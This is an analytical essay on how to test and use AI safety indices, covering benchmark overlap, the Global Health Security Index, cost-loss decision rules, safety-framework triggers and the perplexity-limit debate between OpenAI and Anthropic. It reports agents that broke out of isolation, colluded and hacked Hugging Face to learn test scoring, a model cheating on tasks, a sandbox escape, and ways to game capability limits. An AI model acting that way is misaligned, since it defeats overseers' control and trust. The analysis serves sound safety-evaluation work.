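The indices share tests, indicators and evidence, which weakens the case for trusting them where they agree. Concordia AI and the Center for AI Safety both use the MASK honesty test. The Future of Life Institute uses the center's benchmarks in its Current Harms domain. Its Safety Frameworks domain follows SaferAI's indicators and draws on evidence SaferAI supplied, though the institute's own reviewers do the scoring.

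The overlap varies a lot. In the summer 2026 edition, the center's benchmarks are one of nine indicators in one of six domains. If reviewers weighted the indicators equally, these benchmarks would determine only 1/54 of the overall score, or about 2%. SaferAI's indicators structure a whole domain, which is a sixth of the score. Suppose the institute's reviewers scored that domain exactly as SaferAI does, and scores in the six domains were uncorrelated and equally spread. That one domain would be enough to give the overall scores a correlation of 1/√6, or about 0.41, with SaferAI's ratings.

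Rich companies can also afford both safety teams and staff to document their work. This could raise these companies' rank on every index, even if the indices share no evidence.

### Cases where the answer is known

A builder can also run the index on models whose faults are known. A model should score worse after someone removes its safeguards, and a program that makes no judgement should score badly.

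R-Judge fails the second check on its main metric. About 53% of its records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right slightly more than half the time. Wang and colleagues calculated that this program would score 0.69 on the main metric, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. If the score were the average of the accuracy on safe records and the accuracy on unsafe records, the program would get 0.5, the same as guessing.

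On AgentHarm, as on the Center for AI Safety's virology test, a model that tries and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models but recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. An index builder could distinguish incompetence from restraint by reporting refusals and failed attempts separately.

Some tests can no longer tell most models apart. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined HELM Safety, a set of five benchmarks that the Future of Life Institute also uses. On three of its datasets, models passed between 92% and 94% of items on average. These datasets might still identify an unusually weak model, but they can't show which of the leading models is safest.

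### The Global Health Security Index

The best-documented warning that an index may not predict outcomes comes from public health. The Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019, scores 195 countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks. It ranked the United States first. COVID-19 arrived within months, and researchers could compare the scores with how countries fared.

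The early results were poor. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that neither the index nor the World Health Organization's assessment of preparedness correlated with how quickly countries detected COVID-19 or how many people died. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases* points out that the two assessments correlated strongly with each other. Their agreement could have misled people into trusting both.

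The correlation between index scores and death rates depended on the date of the comparison. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) found that major EU countries and the United Kingdom tended to have higher death rates early in the pandemic if their scores were higher (a correlation of 0.52). There was no correlation by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates (−0.55).

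Countries that score well also tend to count their dead more completely and to have older populations, and both make their reported death rates higher. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for these differences in 183 countries. They used excess deaths, which are deaths from all causes beyond the number expected in normal times, and calculated:

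mortality ratio = excess deaths / deaths expected from the country's age structure

The expected number comes from applying American COVID-19 death rates at each age to the country's population. In an invented example, an old country has 3,000 excess deaths per million people and a young one has 1,500. If their age structures predict 4,000 and 1,000 deaths per million, their ratios of excess to expected deaths are 0.75 and 1.5. The old country did twice as well after adjusting for age, even though its death rate was twice as high.

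Before the age correction, the correlation between the index and excess mortality was 0.11, so countries rated as better prepared tended to have slightly higher excess mortality. After the correction it was −0.39, so they tended to have lower excess mortality. The index then accounted for about 15% of the variation in excess mortality between countries (0.39 squared). The link remained after Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for income.

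This supported the index only partly, because the link disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues used excess death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. The United States still ranked first on the index but 41st of 57 high-income countries on the mortality ratio. Some of the researchers also worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index, although they reported the unfavourable results themselves.

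*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) also corrected for age and under-reporting, in 177 countries. It found no meaningful association between preparedness indices and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Infection rates were lower where people had more trust in government and in each other. More recently, PHCC, a New Zealand public health centre, reported that higher scores strongly predicted lower excess mortality in non-island countries but had no meaningful relationship with it in island countries.

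The corrected studies suggest that the index measured something relevant to deaths, though perhaps not mainly preparation. In Ledesma and colleagues' data, the mortality ratio correlated at −0.60 with government effectiveness but only −0.03 with emergency response operations. An AI index could have the same problem if well-run companies have fewer accidents and also write better safety policies, but the policies don't prevent the accidents.

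Researchers could also choose among several defensible death estimates, corrections and end dates, and their choices affected whether the index seemed to work. The builder of an AI index should therefore publish the outcome measure, the corrections and the date of the comparison before the events happen.

### The July 2026 break-in as a test case

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a hacking test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Agents joined even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

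The published readings had given little warning. Concordia AI's first report had rated the GPT family consistently low on loss of control. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 edition gave OpenAI a C+ for risk assessment, the best score of any company in that domain. IMD's clock stayed at 18 minutes from March into early September, although it covers AI that acts outside human control.

There are good reasons not to count this as a clear failure. Concordia AI had tested released models from 2025, while the agents in July ran on newer models, including an internal one that outsiders couldn't have tested. IMD says it does not try to predict uncontrolled AGI, and it has usually waited several months between moves. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by one of the investigators, called the break-in "a major warning shot" and described what about it had surprised even someone who studies such risks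 closely.

But the agents also included GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had evaluated before its release. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that METR had caught Sol cheating on software tasks at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. So at least one narrow test had found behaviour related to what happened in July. This is easy to overrate, because after any accident someone can find a test that seems to have predicted it. METR had also found it reassuring that OpenAI seemed to be detecting misaligned behaviour.

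The Future of Life Institute's written advice to OpenAI was also more informative than the company's overall grade. Using evidence collected by June 3, the institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use, rather than afterwards. In May, Concordia AI had reported that safety on loss-of-control risks was stagnating across the models it tested, which readers would also have missed if they looked only at the overall scores.

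A single event can provide some evidence about an index, but only if the index gives probabilities. Suppose one index had put the chance of such a break-in in 2026 at 5% and another at 20%. The second gave the break-in four times the probability, so someone who had trusted them equally should now put 80% on the second being closer to the truth. IMD's clock reading of 18 minutes didn't include a probability of a break-in, so the event neither supports nor contradicts it. IMD could at least have said whether it had expected such an event, or why the event didn't matter enough to move the clock.

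### What small incidents can test

Catastrophes are too rare to show whether an index's probabilities are right, and one that killed everyone would leave nobody to correct the index. If the true risk of a catastrophe is 1% a year, there is a 90% chance that ten years pass without one. If the risk is 0.1%, the chance is 99%. Ten quiet years are therefore only weak evidence for the lower figure. It would take about 330 years without a catastrophe for the record to be twenty times as likely under the lower figure as under the higher one, and the AI systems would have changed completely by then.

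Smaller incidents and near misses happen often enough to help test the index. A builder could save each developer's reading on January 1 and then count how often that developer's agents break out of their test environments during the year. Suppose the index implies that one developer's agents will do this twice as often as another's for the same amount of use. If the first developer has four of six incidents, this is weak evidence for the index, because it would have at least four 34% of the time even if the two rates were equal. If it has 40 of 60, the evidence is much stronger, because equal rates would give it at least 40 less than 1% of the time.

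Such counts can test an index on only some of the steps towards catastrophe. They could show that the index predicts which agents will break out, but not whether those agents could then kill anyone or avoid being shut down. Developers also fix problems after near misses, so the relationship between small incidents and large ones can change.

Builders also need incident records that are comparable and consistently classified. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log such incidents systematically. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes having two reviewers classify incidents separately and measuring how often they agreed before they discussed their differences. If reviewers often disagree about which incidents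 are severe, a count of severe incidents is a poor test of an index.

As with COVID-19 deaths, the number of incidents a company finds depends partly on how hard it looks. If one company monitors all its agents and finds 20 incidents, while another monitors a tenth of its agents and finds five, the second may have had about 50. An index that predicted more incidents at the second company would fit the corrected counts but not the raw ones. Companies therefore need to report how much agent activity they monitored along with the number of incidents they found.

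## Tying a reading to a decision

An index can pass every validity test and still not help a minister decide whether to pay for a safeguard. That decision depends on the safeguard's cost, the loss it could prevent and the probability of that loss.

### When a safeguard is worth its cost

Suppose a loss of L has a probability p, and a government can pay C for a measure that would avert a share a of it. Without the measure, the expected loss is pL. With it, the government certainly pays C and still expects to lose p(1 − a)L. The measure is worth buying when:

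C + p(1 − a)L < pL

This simplifies to:

p × aL > C

The government should act when the probability of the loss times the avoidable loss exceeds the cost of the measure. The break-even probability is C/(aL), where C is the cost, L is the total loss and a is the fraction of that loss the measure averts. If a measure costs $200 million and averts 40% of a $100 billion loss, the avoidable loss is $40 billion and the break-even probability is $0.2 billion/$40 billion, or 0.5%.

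Whether a measure is worth buying depends on who is choosing. A company that would bear only a twentieth of the loss has an avoidable loss of $2 billion, so buying the same measure is in its own interest only if the probability exceeds 10%. Between 0.5% and 10%, the measure is worth buying for society but not for the company, which is a standard argument for regulation.

The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing $100 billion as equal to a certain loss of $1 billion. Many people would pay extra to avoid the first, especially if the loss were irreversible. People also disagree about what dollar value to assign to human extinction. Both considerations lower the break-even probability, but the decision still requires a probability estimate.

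### Why an index of 62 cannot enter the rule

Suppose the minister has an index reading of 62 instead of a probability. If 62 corresponds to a 0.1% chance of the loss, the measure averts an expected $40 million and isn't worth its $200 million cost. If 62 corresponds to 2%, the measure averts an expected $800 million and is well worth the cost. Two ministers could accept the reading, agree about every cost and still make opposite decisions, because each has privately assumed that it corresponds to a different probability. IMD's reading of 18 minutes to midnight has the same problem.

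Weather forecasters can build such a mapping from records. If an index had stood near 62 in 1,000 comparable periods and a loss had followed in eight of them, a reading of 62 would mean about a 0.8% chance of a loss. No such record exists for AI catastrophes. A builder can ask experts what probability they attach to each level of the index, but then the probability comes from the experts' judgment, and the builder might as well have asked them for it directly or used a causal model that produces one.

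An ordinal reading can support one kind of decision without a mapping. If a government decided that a measure was worth taking at a reading of 60, and higher always means more dangerous, the measure is also worth taking at 62, provided its cost and the loss it could prevent haven't changed. But the government can't tell from the index whether its decision at 60 was right.

When experts disagree, the decision can depend on whether a government uses the median or the mean of their answers. If a panel's median is 0.2% and its mean is 1%, only the mean is above the break-even probability. A government that considers each expert equally likely to be right should use the mean, and should therefore buy the measure.

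### False alarms, misses and the value of a reading

Now suppose the chance of the $100 billion loss in any year is 0.4%. That is below 0.5%, so a government with no other information shouldn't buy the measure. An evaluator offers the government a test that raises an alarm in 90% of the years when the loss is coming and in 10% of the other years.

In 10,000 such years, the loss is coming in 40, and the test detects 36 of them. It also raises 996 false alarms in the other 9,960 years. Only 36 of the 1,032 alarms are correct, or about 3.5%, but that is seven times the break-even probability, so the government should act on every alarm. Doing so costs $206 billion and averts $1,440 billion in losses. The government should therefore pay at most the difference, about $123 million per year, for the test.

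Even with a good alarm for a rare disaster, 96% of the warnings can therefore be false. At these costs, the government can tolerate up to 199 false alarms for each correct one. Real governments may start ignoring the alarm long before that, so its builder should publish the expected rate of false alarms before the first one occurs.

A less accurate test can be worth nothing. If it raised an alarm in 60% of the dangerous years and 50% of the others, an alarm would raise the probability from 0.40% to 0.48%, but the government still shouldn't buy the measure. It would make the same choice without the test, so it shouldn't pay for the test. Another government that could buy the measure for $180 million would have a break-even probability of 0.45%, so the same alarm would change its decision.

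The builder of an index can ask its intended users which reading would make them act differently. If they can't name one, the index may still inform the public, but it has no value for their decision.

### A trigger that someone can carry out

A usable trigger has six parts: an indicator, a threshold, an action, a person responsible, a deadline and a condition for standing down. The table gives an example of each for an invented company that sells access to a capable model.

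| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Indicator | The share of 200 requests for help with biological weapons that an outside team gets the model to answer in 40 hours of expert work |
| Threshold | More than 5% (at least 11 of the 200) |
| Action | Turn off detailed biology answers for everyone except vetted laboratories |
| Person responsible | The head of safety, or the head of security if the head of safety is unreachable |
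| Deadline | 24 hours after the team reports its result |
| Standing down | Two different teams, testing at least two weeks apart, each find 2% or less |

The level for lifting the restriction is lower than the threshold for imposing it. Otherwise, the company would turn biology answers off and on with every test of a model whose success rate is near 5%. The company also needs a rule for missing data. It could treat the threshold as crossed if no outside team has tested the model for 60 days, which removes the temptation to postpone a test that might go badly.

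Chance also affects the result. If the requests are independent and attackers' true success rate is 4%, the team will find at least 11 successes 18% of the time. If the true rate is 7%, it will find fewer than 11 about 17% of the time. Using more requests reduces both errors. If the company can't use more, it should lower the threshold, since turning off some answers for a few weeks does far less harm than helping with an attack.

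The 5% figure needs a justification. Ideally, it would be the success rate at which the harm the action is expected to prevent equals the cost of the action, and a causal model could provide a rough estimate of that rate. In practice, a company will probably have to choose a figure that its experts find defensible and record the reasons.

### Thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks contain some of these parts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development.

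Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The extra requirement makes sense for loss of control and theft, which can happen inside a company. For biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningfully more help than the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year keeps the standard from changing with each new release.

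Most of these thresholds are descriptions rather than numbers. Anthropic's policy at the time set a threshold at models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use biological or similar weapons. Microsoft said it used qualitative thresholds because they were more flexible while the science was young. xAI and Magic relied much more on scores in named benchmarks. A description covers dangers that a benchmark misses, but people inside the company have to decide whether the model fits it, often shortly before a planned release. The European Union's Code of Practice calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't yet reached, so that a company always has another threshold to watch for.

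### Findings that changed a release

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against misuse for weapons and stronger security against theft. It did so because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for weapons, although it had not established that the model had. A company that acts when it lacks proof of safety will have more false alarms and fewer misses than one that waits for proof of danger. This is sensible if safeguards do much less harm than an attack would.

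In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a leap in hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software. In June it released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Epoch AI's outside review, also from June, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws but no clear practical gain in finding them. An index updated only after such a review would have come two months too late to inform the April decision.

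Anthropic also had to judge whether the jump meant AI had begun to speed up its own development. It concluded, partly from interviews with the people involved, that the gains it could identify came from human research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, quotes Anthropic's admission that this was its most direct evidence and also the part it was "least able to substantiate publicly". A faster rise in a capability score could prompt the question, but outsiders had to trust Anthropic for much of the answer.

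*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox (an isolated computing environment). In all these cases, the company responded to a specific finding about a model or an incident, not to a reading on a public index.

### Promises to pause

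A company can also remove a trigger before it is reached. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

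In November, OpenAI argued for shared rules, saying that cautious companies fall behind without them. That reason also fits this retreat, although OpenAI was not defending the change. OpenAI said its own September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

The cost-loss rule partly supports this reason. Suppose a pause costs $200 million and would avert 40% of a $100 billion loss if every company joined, but only 4% if one company paused alone. The break-even probability rises from 0.5% to 5%, even before counting lost customers. But the companies knew about their rivals when they made the promises, and a promise that lapses whenever a competitor keeps going gives the public little protection. A company that means to pause only if others do should state that condition in the trigger and name the others.

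### Perplexity as a shared limit

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a yardstick for a shared limit. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads text in fragments called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then:

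log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A model's log-perplexity is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave each correct token, and its perplexity is e raised to that power. Suppose the model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to three correct tokens. Minus the logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39, and e^1.39 is about 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability sets a minimum perplexity. Log-perplexity is also called *loss*, and the proposal uses the loss after *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

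*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, and the third model 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability would be about 50%, but he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects current methods of checking models' behaviour to work less well as perplexity falls.

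*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central proposal. Developers would commit to a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30. They proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed people, with proof of adequate safeguards required to pass each one. The post includes an indicator and outlines a condition for going further, but Constantin notes that it doesn't specify where the first limit is, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must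 remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh for an opening proposal, but it is accurate until someone supplies the missing parts.

Perplexity has an advantage over the limits on computing power that governments have tried. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. Better algorithms let a company do more with the same computing power, and a lower perplexity would show that gain, whether people or AI systems had found the algorithms.

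### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, called loss an excellent research tool and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But he described three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

Most importantly, pretraining loss doesn't capture the effects of *reinforcement learning*, the later stage that rewards a model for good outputs and teaches it to solve problems and write code. The table combines the losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as Faisal reports them. The last column applies an invented limit of 0.89.

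| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Allowed by a limit of 0.89? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | Yes |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | Yes |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | No |

The limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. A low loss shows that a model is at least fairly capable, but a model with a high loss may be capable too.

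*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a starker example from OpenAI's data. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining, although they came out almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have permitted most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. But pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would restrict OpenAI more now than it would have then.

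Kaplan's second objection, as summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), is that changes in how a company trains a model or formats the test can change the number. His third is that if companies are barred from improving pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he says "may be a more dangerous path", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Reinforcement learning can teach a model to get high marks by fooling the grader, so a company that relied on it more heavily might end up with an equally capable model that behaves worse.

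Kaplan would combine three measures: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants external auditors to work inside the companies and check these measures on unreleased models. In late November Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, citing concerns about AI improving itself, so it too was slowing down at the pretraining stage.

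The two companies disagree less than they appear to in the exchange. Pachocki asked for "perplexity and other measurements", and *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that he had himself listed advances outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing companies as challenges. The main open question is how much a limit on pretraining alone would slow AI down.

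Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate from models with public weights. Among reasoning models whose pretrained versions had the same perplexity, capability rose over time 52% as fast as it did at the open frontier, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If this applied to the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does. Progress under a limit could also be faster than his estimate implies, because companies would move their best researchers and most of their computers to the stages still unrestricted. Halving the speed would still help anyone who needs time to build better monitors, but it would fall short of the stopping point Pachocki has called for.

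### When the measure becomes a target

OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019. Its researchers wanted the number to fall throughout that time, so they had no reason to make a model look worse than it was. A limit based on perplexity would give them a reason, and the past relationship between perplexity and capability might then not hold. This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a statistical pattern to break down once people use it to control something.

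Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It can be extremely capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to something that does occur. An auditor would notice that at once, but might miss a subtler version. Suppose the limit is a log-perplexity of 0.72 and a company's new model would fail with 0.70. The company trains it to give a probability of 0.1%, instead of 40%, to a token that makes up 1% of the test text. This adds 0.01 × ln(0.4/0.001), or about 0.06, to the log-perplexity, and the model passes with 0.76. Its other abilities barely change, and the company can reverse the training later.

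Scores can also differ without any cheating, because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, and each model's log probabilities add up to −90. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, the first model scores 0.90, while the second scores 0.69 and appears to have broken the limit. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit that ignored this difference would bind Anthropic first. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so for now only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set.

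They are more worried about cases where nobody can say what counts as gaming. For example, a company might have good technical reasons to train its models to predict several tokens at once, which would also change the score. Auditors would have to read the training algorithms and data, and try to elicit abilities the company had hidden.

Companies can also game the alternatives, by testing a model with poor tools or training it to fail certain tasks so that its capability score is lower. In the discussion under his post, Davidmanheim argued that perplexity is harder to game than most other plausible measures, though he agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy and that a limit on pretraining alone is insufficient. The risk of gaming is therefore a reason to use auditors and several measures, but it gives little reason to prefer Kaplan's measures to Pachocki's.

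Even a limit that works as intended could lead to a later jump in capability, because companies could keep discovering better training methods that the limit stops them from using. The jump could come if someone stole those methods or the companies relaxed the limit. Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a perplexity limit with a competent adjudicator, because they expect the benefit of the extra time to outweigh the harm from later acceleration. They would support it more strongly if it also restricted work on new algorithms.

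Another option is to limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. Companies would then have an incentive to relabel their work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, therefore want a definition that still works when companies adjust or reframe what they do, and would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss some that matters. They note that the most robust definition would count everything an AI company does, but they reject it, partly because it would leave companies no computing power for safety research.

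### Written risk reports

A decision-maker can also use a written argument about risk instead of a number. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents inside four leading companies between February 16 and March 16, examined the agents' capabilities, their alignment (whether they pursue what their developers intend) and the companies' monitoring. A rogue deployment requires agents that are able and motivated to start one, and monitoring that fails to stop them. A decision-maker who accepts the report's conclusion that agents plausibly had the ability and motive can see that better monitoring is one remedy.

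A report of this kind doesn't supply the probability that the cost-loss rule requires. "Plausibly" could mean 5% to one reader and 50% to another. Such reports are also harder to compare over time than scores, and they go out of date quickly. The July break-in at Hugging Face came four months after METR's assessment window closed, and it involved newer models. METR could make the next edition more useful to decision-makers by adding probabilities for a few defined events, even if the ranges were wide.

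The value of a report also depends on what the reviewers saw and what they were free to publish. METR states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR's later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was much more limited. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August 2026 risk report, and Anthropic could veto or redact the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. But a reader who sees only the reviews that companies allowed to be published can't tell how many unfavourable ones the companies blocked, so the right to publish should be in the contract before the work starts.

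A company could also make a reviewer's conclusion the indicator in a trigger. For example, it could commit to suspend its AI agents' access to the systems that run its training within 24 hours if outside reviewers cannot conclude that its monitoring would catch a rogue deployment. It would restore access only once the reviewers could reach that conclusion. This would be harder to game than a test score, because the reviewers could take account of tricks nobody had foreseen. But the company would have a strong interest in choosing lenient reviewers, so someone else would have to appoint them.

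## Evidence from companies that are rated

An index can do some good even if no minister consults it, because the companies it covers may change their conduct to get a better grade. The Future of Life Institute says it wants its index to strengthen companies' incentives to develop AI responsibly. There is good evidence that ratings get AI companies to publish more, at least while the raters are asking, but very little so far that ratings have made the leading companies' models or practices safer.

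A convincing study of whether a rating changed a company's behaviour needs a change after publication, a comparison group of similar unrated companies, and a reason to rule out other causes. Suppose a rater marks a company down in July because it doesn't reward outsiders who report flaws in its models, and the company starts rewarding them in December. The timing suggests that the rating worked, but if most unrated companies also started such schemes that autumn, the company would probably have done so anyway. If a law requiring the schemes takes effect in January, the law is a better explanation than the rating.

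Improvement among the worst-rated companies is especially easy to misread. A very low grade is often partly due to bad luck, such as a harsh reviewer or a document the rater missed. Bad luck usually doesn't repeat, so the next grade tends to be higher even if the company has changed nothing.

### Polluters and heart surgeons

The strongest studies come from industries other than AI. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) examined how several hundred American firms responded to environmental ratings from KLD, an agency that advised socially minded investors. KLD had expanded its coverage, so some firms were rated for the first time without having done anything to prompt it. Chatterji and Toffel could therefore compare firms that got poor ratings with firms that got better ones or none.

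The firms with poor ratings cut their toxic emissions more than the others did. Chatterji and Toffel expected the strongest response from firms that could improve cheaply or had more to gain from a better reputation. Their outcome measure was emissions, not the firms' later ratings, so a luckier second rating can't explain the result. (Firms estimate their own emissions, but they have a legal duty to report them.)

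Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, found a much worse result in medicine. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. The study used national data on elderly heart attack patients to compare changes in these two states with changes elsewhere. It included all of these patients, not only those who had surgery, because surgeons can choose whom to operate on.

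Surgeons in the two states shifted towards healthier patients. The report cards also helped match patients to suitable hospitals, but overall, costs rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients.

An invented example shows how a surgeon's score can improve while more people die. A surgeon has 80 ordinary patients, of whom 2% die after surgery, and 20 severely ill ones, of whom 10% die. Expected deaths are 1.6 + 2 = 3.6, a rate of 3.6%. If the surgeon turns away the 20 severely ill patients, the published death rate falls to 2%. But if 20% of the patients turned away die without surgery, expected deaths rise to 1.6 + 4 = 5.6. The real report cards corrected for how ill patients were, but a surgeon can notice warning signs that the correction misses.

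### Audits of facial recognition

One AI study compares companies that had already been tested with companies that had not. In 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru tested facial analysis systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, and found large differences in performance between demographic groups. A year later, Raji and Buolamwini tested the three companies' systems again, along with systems from Amazon and Kairos. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024), the first three companies had narrowed the gaps considerably, while the gaps at Amazon and Kairos were about as large as those the first three had shown in 2017.

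If the whole industry had been improving, Amazon and Kairos should have improved too. Five companies are a small sample, and the first three may already have been working on the problem. Still, this is the best evidence that publicly naming AI companies can improve their products, because the researchers measured how the systems performed rather than what the companies said about them.

The improvement may have been narrow. *Saving Face* (2020), a study of the ethics of such audits, found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps in gender classification, a task on which both had faced public audits. Companies may therefore fix only what auditors test. Index builders can partly guard against this by keeping some tests secret and changing them between editions.

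### Why transparency scores rose in 2024

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the closest AI case with repeated scores. It scores developers of large general-purpose models on 100 disclosure indicators, worth one point each, such as whether they reveal how much computing power they used. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) introduced the index and states that one aim is to encourage companies to share more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition.

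| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who gathered the information | Researchers | Developers | 7 developers; researchers for the other 6 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 55 new, 36 revised, 9 unchanged |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The 21-point rise in 2024 came mostly from the scoring process. On average, developers disclosed previously unpublished information on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to their scores. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, released its first model card (a document describing a model) for its flagship and gained 50 points. The index almost certainly caused much of this disclosure, since some of the information appeared in reports that companies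 wrote for it.

But a company can gain points by changing only what it says. The average score on data labour, which covers the people who write and label training data, rose from 17% to 50%, largely because more developers said they used no outside workers. The 11 developers that did not say this averaged 36%. OpenAI gained one point in total, and its only new disclosure was that it could not detect text written by GPT-4.

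The 2024 edition also allows a rough comparison between six developers new to the index and the eight it had scored before. The newcomers scored only one point less on average, so an earlier score seems to have mattered much less than the request for a report. The comparison is imperfect because the newcomers could already read the 2023 indicators, and four of the six had released their models' weights, which usually goes with a higher score. In addition, five of the 19 developers the researchers approached didn't submit reports.

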